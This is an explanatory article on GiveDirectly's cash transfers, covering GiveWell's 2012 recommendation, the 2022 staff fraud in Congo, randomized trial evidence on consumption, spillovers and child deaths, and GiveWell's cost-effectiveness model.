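# GiveDirectly and effective altruism, 2011 to present

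## What is GiveDirectly, and why did GiveWell recommend it in 2012?

GiveDirectly is a nonprofit that sends money to people in extreme poverty, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, and lets them spend it as they choose. Economists call this an unconditional cash transfer. GiveDirectly's main programme pays each household about $1,000 in a single transfer by mobile phone. In 2025, it delivered $146 million to 439,000 people in ten countries across all its programmes, according to its *2025 Risk & Ethics Report* (2026).

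Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. Many effective altruists follow the advice of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that dates from 2007 and publishes a short list of "top charities". In November 2012 GiveWell put GiveDirectly second on that list. The next month Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave GiveDirectly $500,000. Good Ventures' *GiveDirectly — General Support* cites the ranking as the reason for the grant. The ranking was slightly odd because GiveWell had placed GiveDirectly above a deworming charity whose programme it thought more cost-effective.

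GiveDirectly was then very small. Paul Niehaus, Michael Faye, Rohit Wanchoo and Jeremy Shapiro started it in 2008 as graduate students in economic development and ran it privately for three years before opening it to online donations from the public, according to a press account that a blogger reproduced in *Now we're giving somewhere* (2012). The first transfers went out in 2011 in Rarieda, a district of western Kenya, and doubled as a randomized trial. In the trial, 358 recipients got $300 and 140 got $1,000, according to GiveWell's November review, *GiveDirectly* (2012). In the year to August 2012 GiveDirectly paid out $333,994, about 90 cents of every dollar it spent. That ratio left out the time of Niehaus, who ran the charity unpaid for about 20 hours a week, and most of the cost of the trial.

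### How a transfer reaches a household

GiveWell describes the current procedure in *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024). GiveDirectly first chooses a region, looking for high poverty in government surveys, little other aid, a working phone network and permission from the authorities. Field officers then hold a village meeting to explain that the money comes without conditions and will not be repeated. Afterwards they go door to door to take a census, checking each household against a list of residents that local leaders usually supply.

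The household then registers by agreeing to take part and opening a mobile-money account, a kind of bank account that runs on a SIM card and text messages. Opening the account usually requires an identity document. A family without a phone can get one from GiveDirectly, which deducts the price from the transfer. The first payment, 20 to 30 percent of the total, arrives about a month later, and the rest arrives a month after that. Recipients withdraw the money in cash at a local agent's shop. GiveDirectly's staff phone every recipient to ask whether the money came and whether anything went wrong, and a separate internal audit team follows up with a random subset and with anyone whose case prompted a report.

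GiveDirectly added some of these checks because people had gamed earlier versions. In Siaya, another district of western Kenya, staff at first let the village elder lead them to eligible houses, which gave the elder a chance to add friends and relatives. GiveDirectly removed 27 of the 226 people on the initial list there. Most of the 27 either lived in another village or owned a house with a metal roof and had pretended to live in a thatched one. GiveDirectly responded by conducting a full census and no longer using the elder as a guide. For some years it also sent another team to revisit every registered household, but GiveWell notes in its supplementary material on the charity that cheaper checks replaced this step in 2017.

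Cheaper checks can let ineligible people enroll. In 2025, GiveDirectly tried a design in Malawi in which staff met recipients in person only once before paying them. By August, 9.8 percent of the people enrolled were ineligible. Extra verification reduced this to 0.8 percent.

The thatch mattered because until 2017 GiveDirectly usually used it to identify poor households, excluding neighbours with iron roofs. In 2012 GiveWell was not convinced that the two groups differed much in wealth. It also worried that families with iron roofs might have managed their money better, which would mean GiveDirectly was giving cash to people less likely to use it well. The rule also caused resentment. In Siaya, 44 percent of the recipients who answered a survey had noticed somebody complaining or upset about the transfers, though GiveDirectly did not survey the people who had been left out.

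From 2013 GiveDirectly experimented with paying nearly everyone in a poor village. Nine in ten households then qualified, compared with five in ten under the thatch rule, according to GiveDirectly's *What happened when we gave to whole villages*. The change reduced resentment modestly. GiveWell reported that 62 percent of respondents in thatch-only villages had heard complaints about who was ineligible, compared with 46 percent in the other villages.

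When GiveDirectly moved into Homa Bay, a Kenyan county where fewer than 3 percent of homes had thatched roofs, its old thatched-roof rule would have excluded almost everybody, as it explained in *How do we tell who is poor*. (About 45 percent of the people offered money there refused it, which GiveDirectly blamed on rumours that tied the programme to the devil.) Since 2017 the default has been to pay every household in villages where GiveDirectly expects more than 80 percent of residents to be extremely poor. Some money goes to families who are a little better off, but nobody has a reason to fake a thatched roof to qualify.

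### The theft in the Democratic Republic of Congo

All these checks depend on the people doing them being independent of one another. In the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo they were not, and GiveDirectly lost more money than in any earlier case it had disclosed.

Recipients normally register their SIM cards with an independent mobile-money agent. In South Kivu province the nearest agent was often a long and dangerous journey away, so GiveDirectly let its own enrolment staff register the cards. Some of them registered cards in recipients' names, kept those cards, and put different ones in the recipients' phones. When payments began in August 2022, the money went to the cards the staff had kept. According to GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023), the conspirators had recruited colleagues in every layer that should have caught them, including the call centre and the audit team, and those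 colleagues suppressed complaints from families who had received nothing.

GiveDirectly disclosed the theft in June 2023 and at first estimated it at about $900,000. The money came from a two-year programme worth $7 million, according to Beasley (2023) in *GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme*. By November, GiveDirectly had completed its investigation, raised the total to just under $1.2 million and the number of affected families to 1,900, and recovered $11,500.

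The loss came to 0.8 percent of everything GiveDirectly delivered worldwide in 2022, which is low by the standards of aid, but more than a third of the 5,191 families in the programme lost their first five months of payments. Some had borrowed against money that never came, as one mother of six told reporters in an investigation that The African Mirror reprinted as *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts*.

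As GiveDirectly pointed out, its own auditors did find the fraud, but they were newly hired and were looking at a different programme, in neighbouring Ituri, where payments had not yet begun. The auditors already in place had been part of the problem. The weakness was not entirely new. After an earlier fraud in Uganda, Niehaus had told GiveWell that staff in a small country office held several roles and so had more leverage, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Paul Niehaus of GiveDirectly on September 5*.

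GiveDirectly's response was fairly thorough. It stopped payments in January 2023, replaced much of its Congolese staff, referred suspects to prosecutors, and brought in outside assessors. It also restricted the SIM exception to cases with extra controls and opened an external whistleblowing line. GiveDirectly resumed payments in February 2024, starting with one pilot village, and promised to repay the 1,900 families from other funds.

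Known losses have since been small, at 0.27 percent of the money delivered in 2025. GiveDirectly includes bribes and thefts that happen after the recipient has the cash, but the figure excludes undetected fraud. The exception in 2025 was again in Congo, where a project for displaced people that relied on remote enrolment and payment lost 2.98 percent. This problem is unlikely to go away, because a growing share of the world's poorest people live in the places where safeguards are hardest to run.

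### GiveWell's case for cash

In 2012 GiveDirectly was a young charity with its accounts in order and an unusual idea. GiveWell called it a standout in the April version of its review, *GiveDirectly* (2012), but preferred the two charities it rated highest, both of which ran health programmes.

A month later, a GiveWell staff member asked how to defend that preference against a serious advocate of cash. GiveWell's *Giving cash versus giving bednets* starts from the presumption that buying something for poor people instead of giving them the money is paternalistic, because the donor is deciding on their behalf. This needs a justification, since people usually know more about their own needs than a foreign donor does.

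GiveWell thought that insecticide-treated bednets could meet this demand. A net protects neighbours as well as the sleeper, because it kills or exhausts mosquitoes that would have bitten someone else. In its model, GiveWell attributed half the benefit to this community effect, which a family has little reason to count when deciding whether to buy a net. Most of the lives saved are young children's, under the age of five, who have no money and no say in how the household spends it. Families may also reasonably decline to buy nets they expect to get free. In one Kenyan trial, charging 60 cents for a net cut take-up by 60 percent.

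Niehaus replied in the comments that he found the point about neighbours the most convincing and had given to bednet charities because of it. He was more doubtful about the point on children, and asked whether any data showed that parents cared too little. The GiveWell author answered that the argument requires only the weaker claim that parents care less about their children than the children care about themselves. This logic seems right to me, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is, which a donor would need to know.

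The same author later argued against paternalism on the grounds that outsiders may reason more calmly about malaria or savings but know less about local conditions and values. On average, that lack of knowledge probably does more harm than the calmer reasoning does good. On this view, paternalism is a question of efficiency, and good enough evidence can justify giving people a net or a pill instead of cash.

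By November GiveWell had visited Kenya and seen GiveDirectly's first-year results. In *Our top charities for the 2012 giving season* (2012) it ranked the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, first, GiveDirectly second and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats people for parasitic worms, third. It suggested that donors split their money 70/20/10.

GiveWell's central argument was that cash faces an unusually low burden of proof. With most programmes, an evaluator has to show that the activity improves people's lives in some way. GiveWell had for years accepted higher income or consumption among the poor as good evidence of improvement, so with cash an evaluator mostly has to show that the money arrived. In *The case for cash* (December 2012), GiveWell admitted that this argument was close to a tautology, and that it did not establish how large the benefit was,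 or even that the benefit outweighed any harm.

GiveWell based its estimate of the size of the benefit on the returns recipients could earn by investing the money. Two long-term studies had found returns of 35 to 75 percent a year on money that recipients invested. A purchase can earn a high return by ending a recurring expense. Kenyan recipients told GiveWell that a thatched roof needed replacing every three or four months, at about $12 plus labour each time, an expense that a metal roof ends. GiveDirectly estimated the return on a metal roof at 17 percent a year, but GiveWell's November summary had given roughly 20 percent, so the figure was quite uncertain.

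GiveWell also argued that someone who trusted no experts or academic studies should still be willing to give cash, because giving cash depends on them least. GiveWell was not that sceptical itself, but it did not think the position absurd.

*More on the ranking of our top charities* (2012) explains why GiveWell ranked GiveDirectly above the deworming charity, even though it estimated deworming to be two to five times as cost-effective in financial terms. GiveWell chose its top charities by its usual criteria, but ranked them by where its staff most wanted money to go, all things considered. Staff disagreed about which of the two charities better met the formal criteria, but agreed on GiveDirectly once they considered other factors.

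One consideration was what an extra dollar would do. At GiveDirectly it would go to another household. At the deworming charity it might fill a gap in a programme that a government was already funding, or help to start a new one, and GiveWell had little basis for judging how well either would go. GiveWell had also had trouble communicating with the deworming charity, and had more confidence in GiveDirectly as an organisation. Another consideration was "giving to learn". A funder gets better access than someone who only evaluates, and GiveWell expected to be able to compare GiveDirectly's results with its predictions. Finally, cash was rare in the aid world, and a successful example might change how others worked. One staff member guessed that the first million dollars to GiveDirectly might do more good than any other gift on the list, by helping to make cash the benchmark for charities in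 general, but that nets would be the better use of money beyond that.

So GiveDirectly's second-place ranking did not mean that it did the second-most direct good per dollar. GiveWell told donors who cared only about direct good to give everything to the Against Malaria Foundation, and acknowledged that it could have explained this better.

### The objection from Giving What We Can

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, made its own recommendations at the time and declined to add GiveDirectly. William MacAskill, then its vice president, explained why in late 2012. He accepted that little evidence was needed to show that giving cash does some good, but he thought there were general reasons to expect that a charity giving cash would not be among the best in the world.

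Some of those reasons hold even if poor people are perfectly rational. Families buy for their own benefit, so they spend too little on things that also help their neighbours. A mass programme can deliver deworming drugs for about 50 cents a treatment, a price no villager could get alone. Other reasons are that reliable medical information is scarce in poor villages and that people everywhere give in to temptation at the expense of their future.

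MacAskill also thought the evidence was thin. Researchers had studied cash transfers extensively, but mostly as small, regular supplements to income. By GiveWell's own figures, the programmes in the literature paid between 9 and 27 percent of a recipient's annual consumption, while GiveDirectly paid about 121 percent in a single year. Much of the research behind GiveWell's claim that cash was the best-studied intervention outside health was therefore about a rather different kind of transfer.

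GiveWell replied to the question "can't we do better?" that a donor probably can, but that it is not obvious how, especially without special expertise. This is a weak answer to MacAskill, since bednets and deworming were on the same list and the same donors could fund them. GiveWell's distrust of the estimates was a better answer. The case that deworming raises adult incomes rested mainly on two studies, and GiveWell thought that nets, deworming and cash could rank in any order under plausible assumptions.

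Andreas Mogensen returned to the dispute in Giving What We Can's *Why we (still) don’t recommend GiveDirectly* (2014), after the first Kenyan trial had reported generally positive results. He wrote that the trial partly filled the gap in the evidence, although only about a quarter of the recipient households had received the full-sized transfer. It also suggested that recipients invested about 30 percent of the money, whereas GiveWell's 2012 estimates had assumed 75 percent. The money for one transfer would still pay for nets for more than 160 people or deworming for more than 1,000 children.

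Mogensen attributed the disagreement to Giving What We Can putting more weight on explicit cost-effectiveness estimates, and GiveWell putting more on the qualities of the organisation. The argument about paternalism does little to decide between them, because deworming is largely for children, and GiveWell had already accepted that donors may reasonably buy things for children that their parents would not. A donor in 2012 could have agreed with MacAskill about the programmes and with GiveWell about the organisations. If that donor cared only about direct good, GiveWell's advice was to buy bednets.

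## What have randomized trials found?

In 2014 only one trial of GiveDirectly's transfers had reported results. By late 2024 GiveWell had counted seven studies of GiveDirectly's lump-sum transfers, from five randomized trials in four countries. Each trial compared recipients with a control group that got no cash.

### What recipients gained

Haushofer and Shapiro ran the original trial in Rarieda and followed up after three years. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied a much larger programme in nearby parts of Siaya, where GiveDirectly paid about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households. *Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2021) compared cash with a conventional aid programme in Rwanda. A Kenyan trial by Banerjee and colleagues (2023) mainly tested GiveDirectly's monthly basic income, but some villages received lump sums. Aggarwal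 and colleagues (2024) tracked spending in Malawi and Liberia for up to two years.

GiveWell's review gives these effects on recipients' consumption:

| Trial | Transfer per household | Time of survey | Consumption compared with control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarieda, Kenya | $300 or $1,000 | 9 months | 22% higher |
| Rarieda, Kenya | $300 or $1,000 | 3 years | 9% higher, not statistically significant |
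| Rwanda | about $500 | 13 months | 30% higher |
| Siaya, Kenya | $1,000 | about 18 months | 13% higher |
| Kenya, basic income trial | about $1,000 | about 2 years | 6% higher |
| Malawi | $250 to $750 | 0 to 24 months | large early rise that faded |
| Liberia | $250 to $750 | 0 to 24 months | no statistically significant change |

The rows differ in too many ways to combine into a single curve, but most are consistent with a large early rise in spending that shrinks within a couple of years. The Malawian data show this pattern most directly because researchers collected them monthly.

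The gains shrink partly because people spend the money quickly. Egger and colleagues estimated that recipients in Siaya spent about 93 cents of each dollar within 27 months. Some of that went into durable assets. At the time of the survey, recipients' homes were worth 79 percent more than those of comparable households in control villages, and their other assets, excluding land, were worth 26 percent more.

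Lump sums seem to help recipients make large purchases. In Rarieda, households that received a lump sum were more likely to own expensive durable goods than households that received the same total in monthly payments. This suggests that poor families find it hard to save small payments or to borrow against future ones. In Rwanda, McIntosh and Zeitlin looked for evidence that monthly payments better suit people who struggle to hold on to money, and found none.

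Three of the five trials measured spending on alcohol, tobacco and similar goods, and none found a meaningful increase. In Siaya, recipients reported spending about $6 more a year on alcohol, tobacco and gambling (in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices), a difference well within the margin of error. People probably under-report this kind of spending. The researchers also did few interviews in the first months after payment, so they could not rule out a brief increase. Recipients did not work fewer hours.

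### Do the gains last?

Preliminary results from Siaya suggest that the gains may last much longer than the other trials imply. Five to seven years after the transfers, recipients were still consuming 12 percent more than households in distant control villages, according to figures the researchers sent to GiveWell. The gap was almost the same at 18 months. *Long-Run Enterprise Responses to Redistribution* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2023) also reported early signs of lasting effects on the size and number of businesses in areas that received more cash.

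*Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) puts the long-run gain in consumption at 10 to 13 percent between three and seven years after the transfers. The paper's January 2026 revision still describes these results as unpublished.

Such persistence would be unusual. In Uganda, a grant of about $400 from a different programme raised consumption after two and four years, but the control group had caught up by the ninth year. In Ethiopia, giving unemployed young people $300 raised their earnings after one year but made almost no difference after five.

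A further survey round in Siaya should help settle the matter. GiveWell's *University of California, Berkeley* describes a $1.7 million grant for it, with fieldwork planned until May 2025. The researchers expected that with the full sample they could detect a 7 percent difference in consumption eight to ten years after the transfers.

### Cash against a nutrition programme

Most trials compare cash with nothing, which does not help a donor choose between cash and something else. McIntosh and Zeitlin compared cash with Gikuriro, a US government-funded programme run by Catholic Relief Services to improve the nutrition of young children and pregnant women. Gikuriro offered nutrition lessons, hygiene training, savings groups, and farming schools that handed out seed and small animals.

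The researchers wanted to compare Gikuriro with cash at equal cost, but they could not know the programme's exact cost until it was over. They therefore assigned 74 villages to Gikuriro, 74 to a control group and 66 to one of three small cash transfers whose costs bracketed their forecast for Gikuriro. Afterwards they used the differences between the three amounts to estimate what cash would have achieved at Gikuriro's actual cost. Another 34 villages got a much larger transfer.

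Gikuriro turned out to cost $142 per participating household. A household that took part in everything received training and inputs worth about $70, of which only $5 was materials. Small cash transfers were also expensive to deliver for their size. GiveDirectly spent $66 to give a household $41, compared with $567 to give a household $532.

After 13 months, Gikuriro had increased savings but had not improved consumption, diet, wealth, anaemia or children's growth. Cash transfers of equal cost did no better on diet or children's growth, but they raised consumption significantly more, and families used some of the money to pay off debts and buy assets. Only the large transfer improved diets and children's growth, and the growth effects were modest, at about 0.1 standard deviations in height, weight and arm circumference for age.

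The comparison put Gikuriro at a slight disadvantage. The programme started slowly, so households had taken part for only eight or nine months by the final survey, compared with about 12 for cash. Many of the chickens, goats and rabbits it gave out soon died. Nutrition lessons might also take more than a year to affect children's height, but the researchers could not keep a control group for longer because local governments wanted to expand the programme.

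GiveDirectly also gave its recipients a flyer about child nutrition, so the trial did not test cash alone. Its results still reflect poorly on Gikuriro, a nutrition program in Rwanda, but they don't show that small transfers are a good way to improve child nutrition. One large transfer cost as much as four places on Gikuriro, so a donor using large transfers to improve children's growth would have reached far fewer families with the same budget.

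### Do neighbours gain or lose?

A transfer can affect people who never receive it. Recipients spend money at a neighbour's shop, which helps the shopkeeper, but their spending may also raise prices for everyone else. When GiveWell funded research on another Kenyan trial in 2021, it guessed that better evidence on these spillovers could change its estimate of GiveDirectly's cost-effectiveness by a factor of about two (GiveWell, *Oxford University*, 2022).

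The two main trials found opposite results for people who did not receive transfers. In Rarieda, non-recipients in villages where others received transfers consumed 4 percent less than people in control villages after nine months, and 16 percent less after three years. In Siaya, non-recipients living near recipients consumed 13 percent more, about the same gain as recipients.

The comparison villages are part of the explanation. Haushofer and Shapiro assumed that the money did not affect control villages, which could be only about a kilometre away. That is doubtful where people walk to one another's markets. If a control village also benefits, the comparison subtracts its gain from the paid village's gain, and the spillover looks smaller than it is.

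Egger and colleagues designed their trial around this problem. They grouped 653 villages into 68 areas and used a lottery to decide whether one-third or two-thirds of the villages in each area would receive cash. A second lottery chose the villages, and GiveDirectly paid every household in them with a thatched roof, about a third of the total. Because chance determined how much cash arrived around each household, as well as whether its own village was paid, the researchers could compare households with a lot of cash nearby to those with little. They found that nearly all the measurable effects occurred within two kilometres.

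This makes the Siaya estimate more credible, but contaminated control villages cannot fully explain the losses in Rarieda. If nobody was worse off, the comparison would show a loss only if people in the control villages had gained more than non-recipients living near recipients, which seems unlikely.

The trials' results also conflict partly because the researchers surveyed different groups. In the three-year follow-up, Haushofer and Shapiro had data only on non-recipients who were poor enough to qualify. In Siaya, the gains among non-recipients went almost entirely to better-off households that did not qualify. Their annual consumption rose by $411 in price-adjusted dollars, while that of poor households that received no transfer rose by a statistically insignificant $21. Neither trial therefore found much gain for poor non-recipients, though a $21 gain is still very different from a 16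 percent loss.

Neither the Rwandan study nor the basic income trial found a statistically significant spillover on consumption, but both papers report that their designs had little power to detect one.

Even the Siaya design cannot detect an effect that reached the whole study area, because no unaffected villages would be left for comparison. Egger and colleagues thought that any remaining bias probably made their estimates too low. According to GiveWell, the team argued in a later paper that higher prices had more likely harmed distant villages slightly, which would make the estimates too high.

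The team collected more than 320,000 prices for 70 products in 61 markets and found an average increase of only 0.1 percent. Even in the months with the largest transfers, the estimated rise was below 1 percent. Prices probably rose so little because local businesses had spare capacity. In most shops and workshops the owner was the only worker, and the average business outside farming saw about two customers an hour. A mill owner who spends much of the day waiting for customers can grind more maize without charging more.

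Cash transfers may affect prices differently outside Siaya. A government cash programme in the Philippines raised the prices of perishable foods by 6 to 8 percent in the most remote villages with the most recipients, and child stunting increased there. GiveDirectly's whole-village payments often go to poorer and more remote places than Siaya, and a trial in Malawi is measuring their effect on prices.

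### How certain is the multiplier?

Egger and colleagues combined the effects on recipients, neighbours and businesses into a multiplier, the extra local economic output over 29 months divided by the amount transferred. A multiplier of 2.5 means that each dollar transferred generated $2.50 of extra local output.

The number is so large because money spent locally becomes other people's income. The researchers estimated that people spent about 76 cents of each extra dollar on things produced locally. Those who receive that 76 cents then spend 76 percent of it locally. If this continued indefinitely, the total would be 0.76 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about $3.20 for each dollar transferred.

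The actual estimate uses survey data instead of this formula. Adding up spending and investment gives a multiplier of 2.58, and adding up profits, wages and other income gives 2.47. The agreement is reassuring because the two calculations use different data, so an error in one would not automatically appear in the other.

But both numbers are very imprecise. Their standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would typically vary if the experiment were repeated, are 1.44 and 1.71. The conventional 95 percent ranges, about two standard errors either way, run from roughly −0.2 to 5.4 for the spending measure and −0.9 to 5.8 for income. Both include 1, about the multiplier one would expect if non-recipients gained nothing. Using the two measures together, the researchers could reject a multiplier below 1 only at the 7 percent level, short of the usual 5 percent standard.

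Much of the uncertainty comes from the first nine months after payment, when spending was highest and the researchers interviewed the fewest people. Leaving those months out lowers the estimates to 2.07 and 1.44. Using spending data from Rarieda for those months raises the spending measure to 3.14. Money spent on goods from elsewhere adds nothing to local output, and the team calculated that allowing for these imports could reduce the spending measure to about 2.05.

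The evidence that neighbours gained something is stronger than the evidence for any particular multiplier. The 13 percent increase in non-recipients' consumption is statistically significant at the 1 percent level, although its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 23 percent.

### Researchers with ties to GiveDirectly

Niehaus, who co-founded GiveDirectly, chaired its board when he co-wrote the 2022 Siaya paper, which discloses this. According to GiveWell, co-founders co-wrote three of the seven studies: the Siaya paper, its unpublished follow-up and the basic income trial. That count leaves out Jeremy Shapiro, another co-founder, who co-wrote both Rarieda papers. Those papers still reported the worst results for neighbours.

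The Siaya team took several precautions. It used its own staff to count and survey households, and GiveDirectly told GiveWell that other members of the team had led the writing of the paper's narrative sections. The team also filed pre-analysis plans, which commit researchers to outcomes and methods before they see the results. These plans offer less protection for the multiplier, because the team said it would estimate one but didn't fully specify how.

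GiveWell also paid Michael Wiebe to reanalyse the Siaya data. He found no major problems and generally trusted the main results. His findings make coding errors or selective analysis less likely, but a reanalysis of the same data cannot make the estimate of the multiplier more precise.

### Child deaths

In 2023 Walker and colleagues returned to the trial villages in Siaya and asked women about every birth since 2011, recording more than 100,000. Among children born to recipient households from 2015 to 2017, while GiveDirectly was making the transfers, deaths before the age of one fell by 48 percent and deaths before the age of five by 45 percent. In the control group, about 40 in every 1,000 babies died in their first year, so the transfers prevented roughly 19 infant deaths per 1,000 births. A simpler statistical method gives reductions of 44 percent for deaths before the age of one and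 31 percent for deaths before the age of five.

Infant deaths fell by about 40 per 1,000 when the payment period included the month of birth, and hardly at all when the money came before the pregnancy or well after the birth. From 2018 to 2021, the researchers could detect no difference in infant deaths between treatment and control villages.

The money seems to have reduced deaths mainly by helping mothers. Deaths from birth complications and other causes around delivery fell by 75 percent. Women in recipient households worked about 24 fewer hours a week in the three months before and after a birth, a drop of roughly half, and those with infants reported fewer serious health problems. Hospital births rose by 45 percent, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because deaths also fell substantially in places far from a hospital, where hospital births did not increase significantly.

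The transfers also temporarily raised the share of women giving birth by 10 percent. If the extra babies were born to healthier or richer women, that could explain some of the fall in infant deaths. The researchers largely ruled this out because deaths fell most in the first nine months after payments began, among babies conceived before their parents knew they would get any money.

The overall reduction in deaths was one of the study's pre-specified outcomes and remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. The evidence for why deaths fell is weaker, because the researchers had not planned the analysis of working hours and replaced their planned method for studying timing. The planned method suggested that cash increased deaths at every stage of pregnancy and infancy, which contradicted the overall result, and they concluded that it was biased. The data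 also depend on families remembering births and deaths from years earlier, though people rarely forget such events.

There is little other experimental evidence to compare with the Kenyan study. The large transfer in Rwanda appeared to reduce child deaths by 70 percent, but this estimate was based on two deaths among recipients and 13 in the control group, and it was no longer statistically significant after a similar correction. It also concerned children already born, for whom the Kenyan study found little benefit. GiveWell, which had recommended the grant for the Kenyan follow-up, counts only half of the reduction measured in Kenya in its estimates.

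Even if the results are taken at face value, paying every poor household is an expensive way to save children. Walker and colleagues estimated that the programme prevented about 86 deaths. They calculated that paying only women in the last three months of pregnancy would cost about $39,000 per death prevented, less than a third of the figure for the programme as GiveDirectly ran it. Neither figure counts the money's other benefits to the families.

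## How does GiveWell compare cash with other programmes?

McIntosh and Zeitlin could compare cash directly with a nutrition programme because one trial tested both. Such trials are rare, so GiveWell makes most of its comparisons by estimating how much good each programme does per dollar.

Cash is a natural benchmark because giving money away is the simplest thing a charity can do with its budget. If a training course helps poor families less than giving them the money it costs, the course is hard to justify. Cash is also nearly always available as an alternative. By GiveWell's count in 2024, GiveDirectly's large transfers had reached at most 7 percent of the extremely poor households in any of the five countries where its main programme was running.

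GiveWell expects the programmes it funds to do much better than cash. It rates each programme as a multiple of a benchmark and funds those that clear a bar. In August 2024 the bar was 8x for top charities and 10x for everything else. By May 2026 GiveWell had lowered it to 6x because it expected to have more money to give. Most grants are well above the bar, and GiveWell estimates that its 2025 grants averaged about 16x.

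### What the benchmark means

GiveWell measures benefits in units, each equal to the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. The benchmark is 0.003355 units per dollar, so a 1x rating means one unit per $300 or so spent.

GiveWell's benchmark was its older estimate of GiveDirectly's cost-effectiveness in Kenya. GiveDirectly therefore scored 1x by definition, and a programme ten times as cost-effective was called "10x cash". In November 2024 GiveWell raised its estimate for GiveDirectly to between 3x and 4x but kept the old number as the benchmark. If it had raised the benchmark too, every other charity's score would have fallen by about 70 percent, though nothing about those charities had changed.

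A year later GiveWell stopped deriving the benchmark from GiveDirectly. It now uses the cost of doubling a year's consumption for someone living on $2.15 a day, in 2017 dollars adjusted for local prices, and ignores effects on health or on neighbours. This also comes to about 0.003 units per dollar, which is partly why GiveWell chose it. Old and new scores remain comparable, but a programme listed as "10x cash" on an old GiveWell page is only about three times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly on current estimates.

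### Weighing income against lives

To compare cash with malaria pills, GiveWell also needs an exchange rate between income and lives. It calls these rates moral weights and describes their history in GiveWell (2025). For some years staff supplied their own values, which by early 2019 were 48 units for averting a child's death and 85 for an adult's. GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya. Respondents cared more about saving lives, relative to raising incomes, than GiveWell's staff did, and they valued young children's lives above adults'. GiveWell raised both weights to 100.

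In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors how the value of a life varies with age. The weights now rise from 84 for a newborn to 134 for a five-year-old, then fall to 12 for someone over 80. Averaged over the ages at which malaria kills young children, a death averted under the age of five counts for 116 units, and GiveWell uses this figure in its model of cash. (GiveDirectly's response to the 2024 estimate put the weight at about 50, which is close to the figure from early 2019.)

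The surveys give this number only weak support. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that when the exercise was repeated in 2025, about a quarter of Kenyan respondents said no number of extra cash recipients would persuade them to choose cash over saving one more child. Some may have been rejecting the question, but taken literally, their answer implies an infinite weight on a child's life, which no average can represent. GiveWell calls its own approach unsatisfactory. In its podcast episode *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, it describes these as philosophical questions that it has no special ability to answer.

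### A million dollars in Rwanda

Rwanda falls in the middle of GiveWell's five country estimates, so it makes a good example. Suppose a donor gives $1 million. About 85 percent of it reaches recipients, which pays for transfers of $1,100 to 773 households, or 3,323 people. (GiveWell's summary says 850 households, but 773 fits the rest of its arithmetic.)

Each person's share is worth $715 after adjusting for Rwandan prices. GiveWell assumes that people spend 57 percent of it in the first year, which raises their annual consumption by 76 percent, from $533 to $940.

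GiveWell uses a logarithm because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. It multiplies the natural logarithm of 1.76, about 0.57, by 1.44 so that a doubling is worth 1 unit. This gives 0.82 units per person, or 2,723 units in the first year across everyone reached.

Recipients save or invest the rest. GiveWell assumes that they consume 40 percent of it in the second year and that the yearly gain then shrinks by 20 percent a year until the tenth. It also discounts later gains by 4 percent a year. In the Kenyan version of the model, a transfer of $488 per person leads to $641 of extra consumption over the decade, so GiveWell assumes some of the investments pay off. In Rwanda, the later years add 134 percent of the first-year value. GiveWell then subtracts 10 percent because better-off recipients probably gain more, which leaves 5,736 units.

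Next come the neighbours. GiveWell starts with the multiplier of 2.5 from the Siaya trial and reduces it in four steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting multiplier | – | 2.50 |
| Remove recipients' own gains, which the model has already counted | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| Doubts about the size of the Siaya result | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| Poorer, more remote places where everyone is paid | 0.75 | 0.79 |
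| Gains go mostly to better-off neighbours | 0.80 | 0.63 |

GiveWell treats the final figure as the ratio of neighbours' gains to recipients' gains, so neighbours' gains add about 63 percent of 5,736 units, or 3,630.

The middle two adjustments are the most open to dispute. GiveWell reduced the Siaya result because it was imprecise, conflicted with other trials, and was larger than GiveWell expected. Dennis Egger, the lead author of the Siaya paper, thought GiveWell's adjustments were reasonable but on the cautious side. Berk Özler of the World Bank thought they were slightly generous, and after hearing from him GiveWell cut the factor for doubts about the study from 0.65 to 0.60.

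The adjustment for remoteness conflicts with a later economic model by the Siaya team, which predicts larger multipliers in remote places because businesses there have more idle capacity. That model assumes that workers can move easily from farming into shops and workshops. If they cannot move at all, a transfer worth 60 percent of the local economy raises prices by 24 percent and the multiplier falls to 1.1. GiveWell expects the real situation to be between these two cases. Some reduction seems sensible, since government cash programmes in Mexico and the Philippines pushed up food prices in remote villages, but nobody has good evidence for 0.75 in particular.

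Averted deaths add 837 units, less than one might expect. The 3,323 people include about 456 children under five, of whom 4.7 percent would otherwise die. GiveWell halves the 45 percent reduction in child deaths measured in Kenya to about 23 percent, which gives 4.8 deaths averted, worth 558 units. It then adds half that amount for adults.

Finally, GiveWell adds a net 8 percent for effects it does not model in detail. It adjusts upward for better adult health and child development, and downward for fraud, envy in villages that GiveDirectly passes over, and the chance that GiveDirectly moves its own flexible funds elsewhere.

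| Benefit from $1 million in Rwanda | Units of value |
|---|---|
| Recipients' consumption | 5,736 |
| Neighbours' consumption | 3,630 |
| Deaths averted | 837 |
| Other effects | 818 |
| Total | 11,021 |

That is about 0.011 units per dollar. Dividing by the benchmark of 0.003355 gives 3.3x.

### Why the estimate tripled in 2024

GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* reports its first formal review of the evidence on GiveDirectly since 2019. GiveWell estimated that the programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had previously thought, although GiveDirectly's only change had been to work in more places. Estimates for the five countries ranged from 2.6x in Kenya to 3.8x in Malawi.

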